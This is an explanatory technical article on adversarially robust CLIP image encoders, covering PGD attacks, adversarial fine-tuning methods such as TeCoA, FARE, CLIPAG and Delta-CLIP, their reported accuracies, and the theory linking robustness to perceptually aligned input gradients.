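# Perceptual alignment in adversarially robust CLIP and vision-language encoders

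## CLIP, adversarial perturbations and three meanings of perceptual alignment

Perceptual alignment is the degree to which a vision model's responses to images agree with what people see in them. Interest in it grew out of work on defending image classifiers against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to their input. Training classifiers to withstand such changes had unintended side effects. The pixels that most affected their output formed patterns a person could recognise, and changing an image step by step to raise the score of a class produced a picture of that class. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, differs from those classifiers because it matches images with text. Several groups have since trained CLIP's image encoder to withstand such changes, but it is an open question which of the side effects also occur there.

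### How CLIP compares images and text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained the two encoders together from scratch. They had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned too slowly. They switched to the easier task of working out which caption in a batch belongs to which image.

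The comparison uses cosine similarity. One scales both embeddings to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For a batch of N pairs, with scaled image embeddings $u_i$ and text embeddings $v_j$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

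The first term is small when image i is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption i is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. It started at 0.07 and changed during training. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

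A trained CLIP model can classify images "zero-shot", meaning for a task it never trained on. One writes a caption for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, embeds all the captions and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of several hundred, and a photograph of a dog had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0).

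| Caption | Text embedding | Cosine similarity | Probability at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 99% |
| A photo of a cat | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 1% |
| A photo of a truck | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.02% |

The last column shows the similarities after dividing each by τ and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. With this procedure CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, matching the original ResNet-50 network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set. The wording of the caption matters a little because a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds.

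### Perturbations, radii and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen by optimisation to alter a model's output. In the example above, an attacker would look for a change to the dog photograph that is too slight for a person to notice but moves its embedding to, say, (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Its similarity to the dog caption then falls to 0.77 and its similarity to the cat caption rises to 0.93, so CLIP assigns "cat" a probability of 90%.

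Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the perturbations an attacker may use. Usually these are all perturbations of size at most ε, commonly measured by the l-infinity or l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it depends on changes across the whole image.

An l2 radius and an l-infinity radius rule out different changes to an image, so one cannot rank two encoders by comparing the bare numbers. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) used an l2 radius of 1.5 on images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by 1.5 divided by the square root of 150,528, or 0.0039. That is about 1/255, a single step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. The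 same radius also allows a change of 0.1, about 25 steps, to all three colour values of 75 pixels, and that can be visible. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used an l-infinity radius of 4/255, which forbids such a concentrated change but lets every value in the image move by four steps at once, an l2 length of about 6.1.

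The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the input gradient, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the model's output changes when that value changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of the l-infinity version as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right).$$

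Here L is the loss, which grows as the model with parameters θ does worse at predicting the correct answer y. Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the resulting perturbation falls outside S, the set of allowed perturbations, the projection Π brings it back in. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced this with a problem in two layers:

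$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. If the inner maximum were exact, a small value of the whole expression would guarantee that no allowed attack does much damage. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum, and the evidence for trusting the approximation is experimental. When Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations could still exist. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, kept 46% robust accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers under a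 stated attack, as opposed to clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images.

Adversarial robustness has little to do with the robustness for which CLIP first became known. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP was more robust than comparable ImageNet classifiers to changes in the style or source of images. But ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to an attacker who optimises the pixels.

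### What researchers found in robust classifiers

The early findings concern classifiers with a fixed list of classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly wanted to explain why adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. They used a toy problem in which each example has one feature that agrees with the correct label 95% of the time and a great many others that are each only weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones together and reduce its accuracy to below 1%. They proved that in this setting any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. Adversarial training therefore pushes a model to discard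 information that predicts the label but that small perturbations can reverse.

They then examined real networks. In a standard classifier, the input gradient looked like noise. In adversarially trained ones, it followed edges and other visible features of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display. They also ran PGD with radii much larger than those used in training. This produced noisy versions of the original picture on standard classifiers, and pictures that people could take for a different class on robust ones. They reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them too will be closer to human vision. This is plausible, but a model can share that insensitivity with people and still differ from them in most other respects. They called these experiments exploratory.

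Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this observation to synthesize images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They drew a random starting image from a simple statistical model of the target class, then used PGD to raise the classifier's score for that class. With one robust ResNet-50 per dataset and no generative model, they produced images, filled in missing regions and turned horses into zebras. The classifier they used for the ImageNet images was only 45% accurate.

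The pictures beat BigGAN, then the leading generator, by 259 to 233 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate network classifies with confidence. They did far worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues said this was likely because their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score. The same problem may arise whenever one neural network is used to score images optimised against another.

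Two later results suggested that the link with robustness was general. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) reported the same image-forming behaviour under randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input and involves no adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, training classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients, and found that the classifiers became significantly more robust.

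### Three properties under one name

"Perceptual alignment" now refers to at least three properties, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

To test whether input gradients are recognisable, one computes the gradient once for a single image and target, and asks whether a person can see something related to the target in it. Producing recognisable images by optimisation takes hundreds of such gradients in succession, along with a starting image, a step size and any other parts of the procedure. To test agreement with human similarity judgements, one embeds existing images, compares the embeddings by cosine similarity, and checks whether the pairs that score as similar are the ones people call similar. This last test involves no gradients.

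Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, noted that some researchers used the phrase "perceptually aligned gradients" for how the gradient looks and others for the ability to generate images. They kept the name for both. They did not include a third meaning, agreement with human similarity judgements. It comes from separate work on perceptual metrics, which are distances between images meant to match how alike people find them.

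An encoder can agree with people about similarity without having recognisable gradients, because similarity judgements test it only on natural images. Its gradients also depend on how it responds to images that differ slightly from natural ones, with faint patterns no camera would produce. Two encoders could therefore give nearly identical embeddings to every photograph ever taken and still have quite different gradients. For example, Croce and colleagues found that DINO, an image encoder trained without captions or adversarial examples, picked the same image as people in 90.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, but in only 1.1% under attack. Ordinary CLIP also agreed with people well above chance, yet optimising pixels to reconstruct a picture from its CLIP embedding produced only noise.

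Recognisable images can also appear without robust training. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used ordinary CLIP models and changed only the optimisation. It built the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, adjusted all the layers together, and applied random shifts and noise at every step. This produced recognisable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland, whereas optimising the pixels of a single full-resolution image against the same kind of model produced adversarial patterns. Whether an optimised image is recognisable therefore depends on both the encoder and the procedure, so isolating the encoder's contribution requires changing the encoder while keeping the procedure fixed.

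Robust training also doesn't guarantee a sensible picture. Santurkar and colleagues found that some of their l-infinity-robust horse and zebra classifiers had learned to respond to something other than the animals, probably the backgrounds, and didn't produce meaningful translations. An encoder could also have excellent gradients but judge similarity poorly. If it responded only to the kind of object in a picture, its gradient for "dog" might look very much like a dog, but it would rate a sleeping dog and a leaping dog as the same image, even though people see them as different.

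Agreement with humans can mean several things. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP model through 65 epochs of ordinary training. Its agreement with human ratings of image quality, on pictures with distortions such as noise, peaked early and then declined, while its classification accuracy and robustness to random noise increased. This is a single model, and quantities that all drift over a training run will correlate whether or not they share a cause, but the result shows that agreement about visible distortions and robustness to noise can move in opposite directions. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) instead measures asymmetric mistakes, where a model or a person takes A for B more often than B for A. Robustness-trained models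 matched people on the overall amount of asymmetry. The individual effects were weak in both, but they were spread broadly over the categories in people and confined to a narrow set in the models.

### Why CLIP is a new case

With a classifier trained on ImageNet, one can ask which pixel changes would make an image more like any of 1,000 classes, such as goldfish. CLIP accepts any short text as a target, including a season, a painting style or a scene with several objects. If the findings carry over to CLIP, the gradients and pictures should match the whole caption, which is a harder test than resembling one of a fixed set of categories. Adversarial training also has to change, because it teaches a classifier to keep predicting the correct label when an image is perturbed, and a CLIP encoder has no labels of its own. Its trainers must first decide what the perturbation should leave unchanged.

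CLIP's encoder is also built into other systems far more often than a typical classifier is. Ganz and Elad list several image generation and editing tools that use its similarity scores to guide their output. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses CLIP for the visual perception of agents in a language game and a language model for the reasoning. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) describes multimodal language models such as BLIP-2, which join a pretrained vision encoder to a large language model. A weakness in the encoder can carry over to all of these systems, and an improvement might too. The improvement is less certain to carry over to multimodal language models, because they work from the encoder's image features and do not choose words by cosine similarity to a caption, so better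 similarity scores in CLIP do not necessarily lead to better answers about an image.

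## How CLIP image encoders are trained to be robust

Most methods for making CLIP robust adapt the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They differ in what the loss compares the perturbed image's embedding with. TeCoA compares it with captions that name ImageNet's classes, CLIPAG with the image's own caption, and FARE with the original CLIP's embedding of the unperturbed image. This choice largely determines how much of CLIP's original behaviour the robust encoder keeps.

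All three methods train only the image encoder. The text encoder's parameters stay frozen, so every caption keeps its original CLIP embedding. The image encoders are mostly vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them together. Their names give the network size and the patch width in pixels. ViT-B/32 is a "base" network with 32-pixel patches, ViT-L/14 a "large" one with 14-pixel patches, and ViT-H/14 a "huge" one with 14-pixel patches.

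### TeCoA: training against class names

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) came first. It treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and trains it much as one would train any other robust classifier. The text encoder embeds one caption for each of the 1,000 classes, and those embeddings stay fixed. If φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, $t_k$ the caption for class k and y the correct class, the loss on a perturbed image z is

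$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class, so the loss grows as that probability falls.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-L/14 encoders with this loss. In each training step, they took 128 labelled photographs from ImageNet and ran PGD on each for ten steps of 1/255 within the chosen radius. They then computed the loss on the perturbed photographs and adjusted φ slightly to lower it. They made two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP originally. They trained one encoder with a radius of 2/255 and another with 4/255, here called TeCoA-2 and TeCoA-4.

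Training settings matter a good deal. The original TeCoA encoder was a ViT-B/32 trained for ten epochs at a radius of 1/255, with only two attack steps per image. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same network at the same radius with their own settings, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 70.3%, and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. Two papers that report results for "TeCoA" can therefore be describing encoders whose accuracy differs by some 15 points.

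### FARE: holding the embedding in place

Schlarmann and colleagues had two objections to TeCoA's loss. It uses only 1,000 captions, so training may distort an image's similarity to any other text. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training could change the embedding's length without affecting the loss, but multimodal language models use embeddings without normalizing them.

Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses no labels and no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$, and trains a second copy φ to minimise

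$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

In each training step, the frozen encoder embeds the clean image x. PGD then searches for an allowed perturbed version z whose embedding under φ is as far as possible from the frozen encoder's embedding of x, and training updates φ to bring the two embeddings closer. Since the allowed versions include the unperturbed image, a small loss means that φ gives clean images nearly the same embeddings as the original CLIP. The number of attack steps, the batch size and the images are the same as for TeCoA.

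The three-number example from the previous section shows how the two losses differ. The original CLIP embeds the dog photograph as (0.8, 0.6, 0), and TeCoA uses only the captions for dog, cat and truck. The table gives both losses for several embeddings an encoder might assign to a perturbed version of the photograph, with τ = 0.07.

| Embedding of the perturbed photograph | TeCoA loss | FARE loss |
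|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0), the same as the original | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), after a successful attack | 2.39 | 0.29 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), identical to the dog caption's | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| (1.6, 1.2, 0), the original at twice the length | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Both losses penalise the successful attack. But TeCoA's loss is slightly lower when the photograph's embedding is identical to the dog caption's than when it stays where CLIP put it. Suppose the caption "a dog asleep in the sun" had the embedding (1, 0, 0). Moving the photograph's embedding to the dog caption's would reduce its similarity to this caption from 0.8 to 0.6, but TeCoA's loss would not include that drop because the caption isn't on its list. An encoder that went far in this direction would place all photographs of dogs close together and lose much of what distinguishes them. FARE penalises the move, and it also penalises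 the doubling in length, which TeCoA does not.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound on how far fine-tuning can change the similarity between an image and any text t:

$$\left|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\right|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2.$$

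Here $\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, the image's similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1.

With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the difference between the two cosines is the dot product of the text embedding with the difference between the two image embeddings, so it is at most the distance between those image embeddings. The factor of 2 comes from the scaling. The bound has one term for the distance between the original image embeddings and another for the difference in their lengths, which is never greater than that distance.

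The argument works for any two image embeddings, so it also covers a perturbed image. If L is the FARE loss for an image x, then no allowed attack can move the image's similarity to any caption by more than $2\sqrt{L}/\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2$ from its value for the clean image under the original encoder. An attacker can't change the predicted class if the best caption leads the next by more than twice that amount. This is a good reason to expect FARE to carry over to captions not considered during training. However, the bound does not guarantee that L is small. PGD only approximates the maximum that defines L, and an encoder that keeps L small on ImageNet photographs may do worse on other kinds of pictures.

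Because FARE keeps the embedding space intact, its encoder can also replace CLIP in a larger system without retraining the rest, which was the purpose of the method. The theoretical case for this replacement is a little weaker than it looks. A vision transformer outputs one vector per patch and a summary vector called the class token, and FARE's loss constrains only the class token. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the two multimodal language models that Schlarmann and colleagues tested, use the vectors for all the patches, and LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer. The reason for leaving the patch vectors out of the loss is experimental, since early tests with a loss on all the vectors used more memory and computing time and brought no improvement.

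Schlarmann and colleagues gave up some robustness in FARE to preserve clean accuracy, because they wanted an encoder that could replace CLIP elsewhere. On the smaller ViT-B/32, a learning rate ten times higher than the one they chose raised robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on other image sets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Replacing the squared l2 distance with an l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, barely changed the results.

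### Sim-CLIP

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaced FARE's distance with cosine similarity and dropped the frozen copy of the encoder. The encoder being trained embeds both the clean image and its perturbed version, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Without a fixed target like FARE's, the encoder could minimize this loss by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this, *Sim-CLIP* treats one embedding as a constant while computing the update for the other, then swaps their roles and averages the two results.

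FARE measures distances between embeddings, so Hossain and Imteaj's argument that its l2 loss puts the similarity of pixels ahead of meaning is not very convincing. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures agree. Sim-CLIP differs from FARE in that it ignores the length of embeddings, as TeCoA does, and its loss does not compare the encoder with the original CLIP. Only a low learning rate and a short training run keep the encoder close to the original. This seems to be enough in practice, since Hossain and Imteaj used the encoder in LLaVA without retraining the rest and reported better captions than with FARE. Their account of the attack is unclear, because they say that they discard ImageNet's labels but define the perturbation by a cross-entropy loss on the true label.

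### CLIPAG: training on images with captions

CLIPAG had a different aim. Ganz and Elad wanted recognisable gradients more than robustness, and they worried that heavy adversarial training would destroy the broad knowledge that makes CLIP useful for generating images. Earlier work on classifiers had found recognisable gradients even after training with small perturbations, so they used the small l2 radius of 1.5. They trained on pairs of images x and captions t, and wrote the problem as

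$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,t)}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le1.5}L_{\mathrm{SIM}}\left(\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\psi(t)\right),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{SIM}}$ falls as the cosine similarity between the image and its caption rises.

Each training step takes a batch of images and their captions, and the frozen text encoder embeds the captions. PGD then takes five steps on each image to make it less similar to its caption. In the usual l2 version of the attack, each step moves a fixed distance along the gradient, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than 1.5 down to 1.5. Training then updates the image encoder's parameters to make the perturbed images more similar to their captions.

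The formula includes only matching pairs, but Ganz and Elad say the procedure accounts for CLIP's contrastive training over batches. Training needs the other captions in the batch because an encoder could otherwise do fairly well by placing every image near the average caption. They used an effective batch size of 40,960, which they reached on eight GPUs by summing gradients over ten smaller batches before each update. The pairs came from three public image-caption datasets and about 4% of a fourth, LAION-400M.

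This loss preserves the correspondence between pictures and descriptions. Unlike FARE, it lets an image's embedding move away from its original position, as long as it moves towards the caption. TeCoA also allows this, but its captions only name a class, while a web caption may mention a setting, a style or several objects. CLIPAG should therefore keep more of the detail that a text prompt can refer to than TeCoA does. However, captions omit most of what is in a picture, and the loss has no term to preserve the omitted details.

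Freezing the text encoder halved the number of parameters to train, and Ganz and Elad expected it to stabilise training. A later experiment supports the choice. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also trains CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images with web captions, and got significantly worse results when it trained the text encoder too. Its explanation is that the attack never changes the text, so training the text encoder only distorts a good set of targets. Making the text encoder robust requires attacks on the text, which *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used in a separate training run.

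### Delta-CLIP: adversarial training from the start

All the encoders described so far began as ordinary CLIP models. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image encoder adversarially from scratch, because they suspected that brief adversarial training on ImageNet causes overfitting. Their model, Delta-CLIP, uses CLIP's contrastive loss with perturbed images in place of clean ones. PGD perturbs the images in each batch so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them with the right ones. The caption embeddings come from a frozen text encoder pretrained on clean data.

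The main obstacle to adversarial training is the computation it requires. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten steps per image would multiply the total by about eleven. Wang and colleagues reduced this by using far fewer steps and showing the encoder most of its images at low resolution.

| Stage | Image size in pixels | PGD steps | Radius | Training images |
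|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

With 14-pixel patches, an image has 64 patches in the first stage and 576 in the last. Almost nine tenths of the training took place in the first stage, where each image needs the least compute. The last stage also matches the resolution that LLaVA uses. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The encoder processed 5.76 billion images, counting repeats, which is over 2,000 times as many as in two passes over ImageNet.

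The images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned images from the web. Wang and colleagues used equal parts original captions and synthetic captions, which a model wrote to describe the images more fully. They also added a second loss that trains the model to generate captions, because it seemed to improve both clean and robust performance in early experiments.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

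Wang and colleagues compared Delta-CLIP with the TeCoA and FARE encoders on ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy by running two strong PGD variants for 100 steps each on 1,000 randomly chosen images, with a radius of 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14 at 336 pixels | 76.6 | 0 |
| TeCoA-2, L/14 | 80.1 | 35.7 |
| FARE-2, L/14 | 74.5 | 17.4 |
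| TeCoA-4, L/14 | 74.9 | 42.5 |
| FARE-4, L/14 | 70.8 | 35.4 |
| Delta-CLIP, H/14 at 336 pixels | 74.8 | 60.0 |

The TeCoA and FARE encoders started from OpenAI's 224-pixel L/14 model, whose clean accuracy is 75.5%. Training at 4/255 lowered that accuracy by 0.6 points for TeCoA and 4.7 points for FARE.

ImageNet favors TeCoA, which trained on ImageNet's labels, so TeCoA's results in this table are not meaningfully zero-shot. TeCoA-2 even has higher clean accuracy than the CLIP model it came from, and it matches FARE-4 on attacked images, although FARE-4 trained with twice the radius. FARE used the same images but not their labels. On 13 other image datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE-4 had higher average clean accuracy than TeCoA, 61.1% against 54.2%, while the two were about equal under attack at 4/255.

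With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 40% has a sampling error of about three points either way. Schlarmann and colleagues used a different random sample and reported 44.3% for TeCoA-4 and 33.3% for FARE-4. Chance is unlikely to explain either TeCoA-4's lead over FARE-4 or Delta-CLIP's 17.5-point lead over TeCoA-4.

Delta-CLIP's lead is harder to explain. Unlike the others, it was trained adversarially from scratch, but it is also a larger network with different training data, richer captions, an extra loss and a higher resolution. Its last training stage used a radius of 8/255, twice that of any other encoder in the table. The higher resolution may also be a disadvantage, since a 336-pixel image gives an attacker more than twice as many values to change as a 224-pixel one. Isolating the effect of training from scratch would require an ordinary CLIP model of the same size, trained on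 the same images and captions and then fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA, which the comparison doesn't include. The comparison does show that an encoder can be highly robust and still classify clean images about as well as OpenAI's CLIP. Results from the fine-tuned encoders had left this uncertain for datasets other than ImageNet.

### Methods since 2025

Much of the later work looks for a compromise between TeCoA, which learns the task well, and FARE, which preserves more of CLIP. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, give a useful account of the choice. They scale embeddings to length 1 and consider the drift Δr, the difference between the new encoder's embedding of a perturbed image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. A loss like FARE's penalises the squared length of Δr, so drift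 in every direction costs the same. Other methods, such as PMG-AFT, ask the new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's probabilities over a list of captions. For small drifts, the penalty is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_ip_j\left((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta r\right)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the embedding of caption i and $p_i$ the probability that the original CLIP gave it.

This second penalty is high when drift changes the balance between two captions to which CLIP gave substantial probability, and zero when drift leaves all the captions' relative similarities unchanged. But if CLIP gave a 99% probability to a photograph showing a dog, every product of two different captions' probabilities is tiny, so the penalty is weak in all directions. The penalty also doesn't account for any distinction that the listed captions don't make.

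Cui and colleagues propose TRAG, which tries to find the important directions by probing the text encoder. It makes small changes to a caption's word embeddings, records which way and how far the caption's embedding moves, and penalises image drift most heavily along those directions. The captions most relevant to an image get the most weight. TRAG adds this penalty to a loss on the training task, which is ImageNet classification in the main experiments.

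With ViT-B/32 encoders trained and tested on perturbations of up to 2/255, TRAG reached 71.2% clean and 41.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.9% and 23.8% for FARE. Unlike TRAG, FARE trains without labels, so this gap exaggerates the benefit of the new penalty. The lead was smaller when averaged over 16 image datasets, where TRAG reached 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. AGFT, which replaces the labels with softened versions of the original CLIP's probabilities, came within 1.5 percentage points of TRAG's average robust accuracy.

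The TeCoA baseline used for comparison with TRAG looks weak. It scored 55.7% on clean ImageNet images, below the 61.9% of the CLIP model it started from, even though it was trained on ImageNet's labels. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with the same loss, and it gained eight points over its starting model. They used a smaller perturbation radius, but other differences in training settings probably explain part of the gap, and may also explain part of TRAG's lead over TeCoA.

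Other comparisons also suggest that the gains are modest. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a TeCoA encoder with a FARE encoder. In one test at 4/255, its overall robust accuracy was within half a point of TeCoA's and of two related methods', but on ViT-L/14 it beat TeCoA by almost 3 points and FARE by nearly 8. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE at the small radius of 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions of ImageNet photographs to guide training. In tests by Cui and colleagues, its average robust accuracy was only half a point above FARE's, and its clean accuracy was a point lower. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) matches the original encoder's clean features, as FARE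 does. It is meant for use inside LLaVA, where its average accuracy on questions about images was 1.4% above FARE's under attack at 8/255.

FARE can also train image encoders that have no paired text encoder, because its loss needs only the image encoder and a frozen copy of it. Croce and colleagues used it on DINO and its successor, DINOv2. TeCoA would need an added classifier to work on these models. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) instead keeps DINOv2's parameters fixed and trains only a few extra input vectors, using 1,600 ImageNet photographs.

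Many newer multimodal language models use SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learns from each image-caption pair separately. FARE was designed to make an encoder robust without retraining the model that uses it, and Schlarmann and colleagues say that it applies to any model in which an embedding layer links images to the rest of the model. In principle that includes SigLIP, so *Dithering Defense* (2026) seems to go too far in claiming that one cannot adversarially train the frozen SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma, a multimodal language model, without retraining the whole model. In principle, FARE's loss would also work as well for DINOv3 as it did for DINOv2. It would take experiments to find out how much clean performance SigLIP or DINOv3 would lose.

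Of the encoders described here, the TeCoA and FARE models are the easiest to obtain. Schlarmann and colleagues published theirs on GitHub, where the original ViT-B/32 TeCoA model is also available. Ganz and Elad promised to release CLIPAG's weights, and Wang and colleagues promised to release Delta-CLIP's.

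## Theory and inspection of input gradients

The training losses described so far only limit how far a perturbation can move an image's embedding, and none has a term for what the input gradient looks like. The limit also constrains the gradient, and a short derivation shows how. This constraint explains why robust training makes gradients smaller, but not why people can recognise things in them.

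### Why adversarial training penalises the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to an image x. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i.$$

Under an l-infinity radius of ε, an attacker can change every value by up to ε. The best choice is to raise a value by ε where its gradient is positive and lower it by ε where its gradient is negative. Every term in the sum is then $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which gives

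$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1.$$

The l1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so to a first approximation it is ordinary training with a penalty on the l1 norm of the gradient.

Among perturbations with $l_2$ norm at most $\varepsilon$, the one that raises the loss most points along the gradient $g$ and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a perturbation with $l_p$ norm at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the "dual" norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

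The approximation is exact for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model's gradient is its list of weights. For an image with 150,528 values, two linear models can have gradients with the same l2 norm even if one has a weight of 0.001 on every value and the other has equal weights on only 1,000 values.

| | Weights on all values | Weights on 1,000 values |
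|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 0.001 | 0.0123 |
| l2 norm of the weights | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| l1 norm of the weights | 150.5 | 12.3 |
| Largest score shift, l-infinity radius 4/255 | 2.36 | 0.19 |
| Largest score shift, l2 radius 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Typical shift if each value moves by 4/255 at random | 0.006 | 0.006 |

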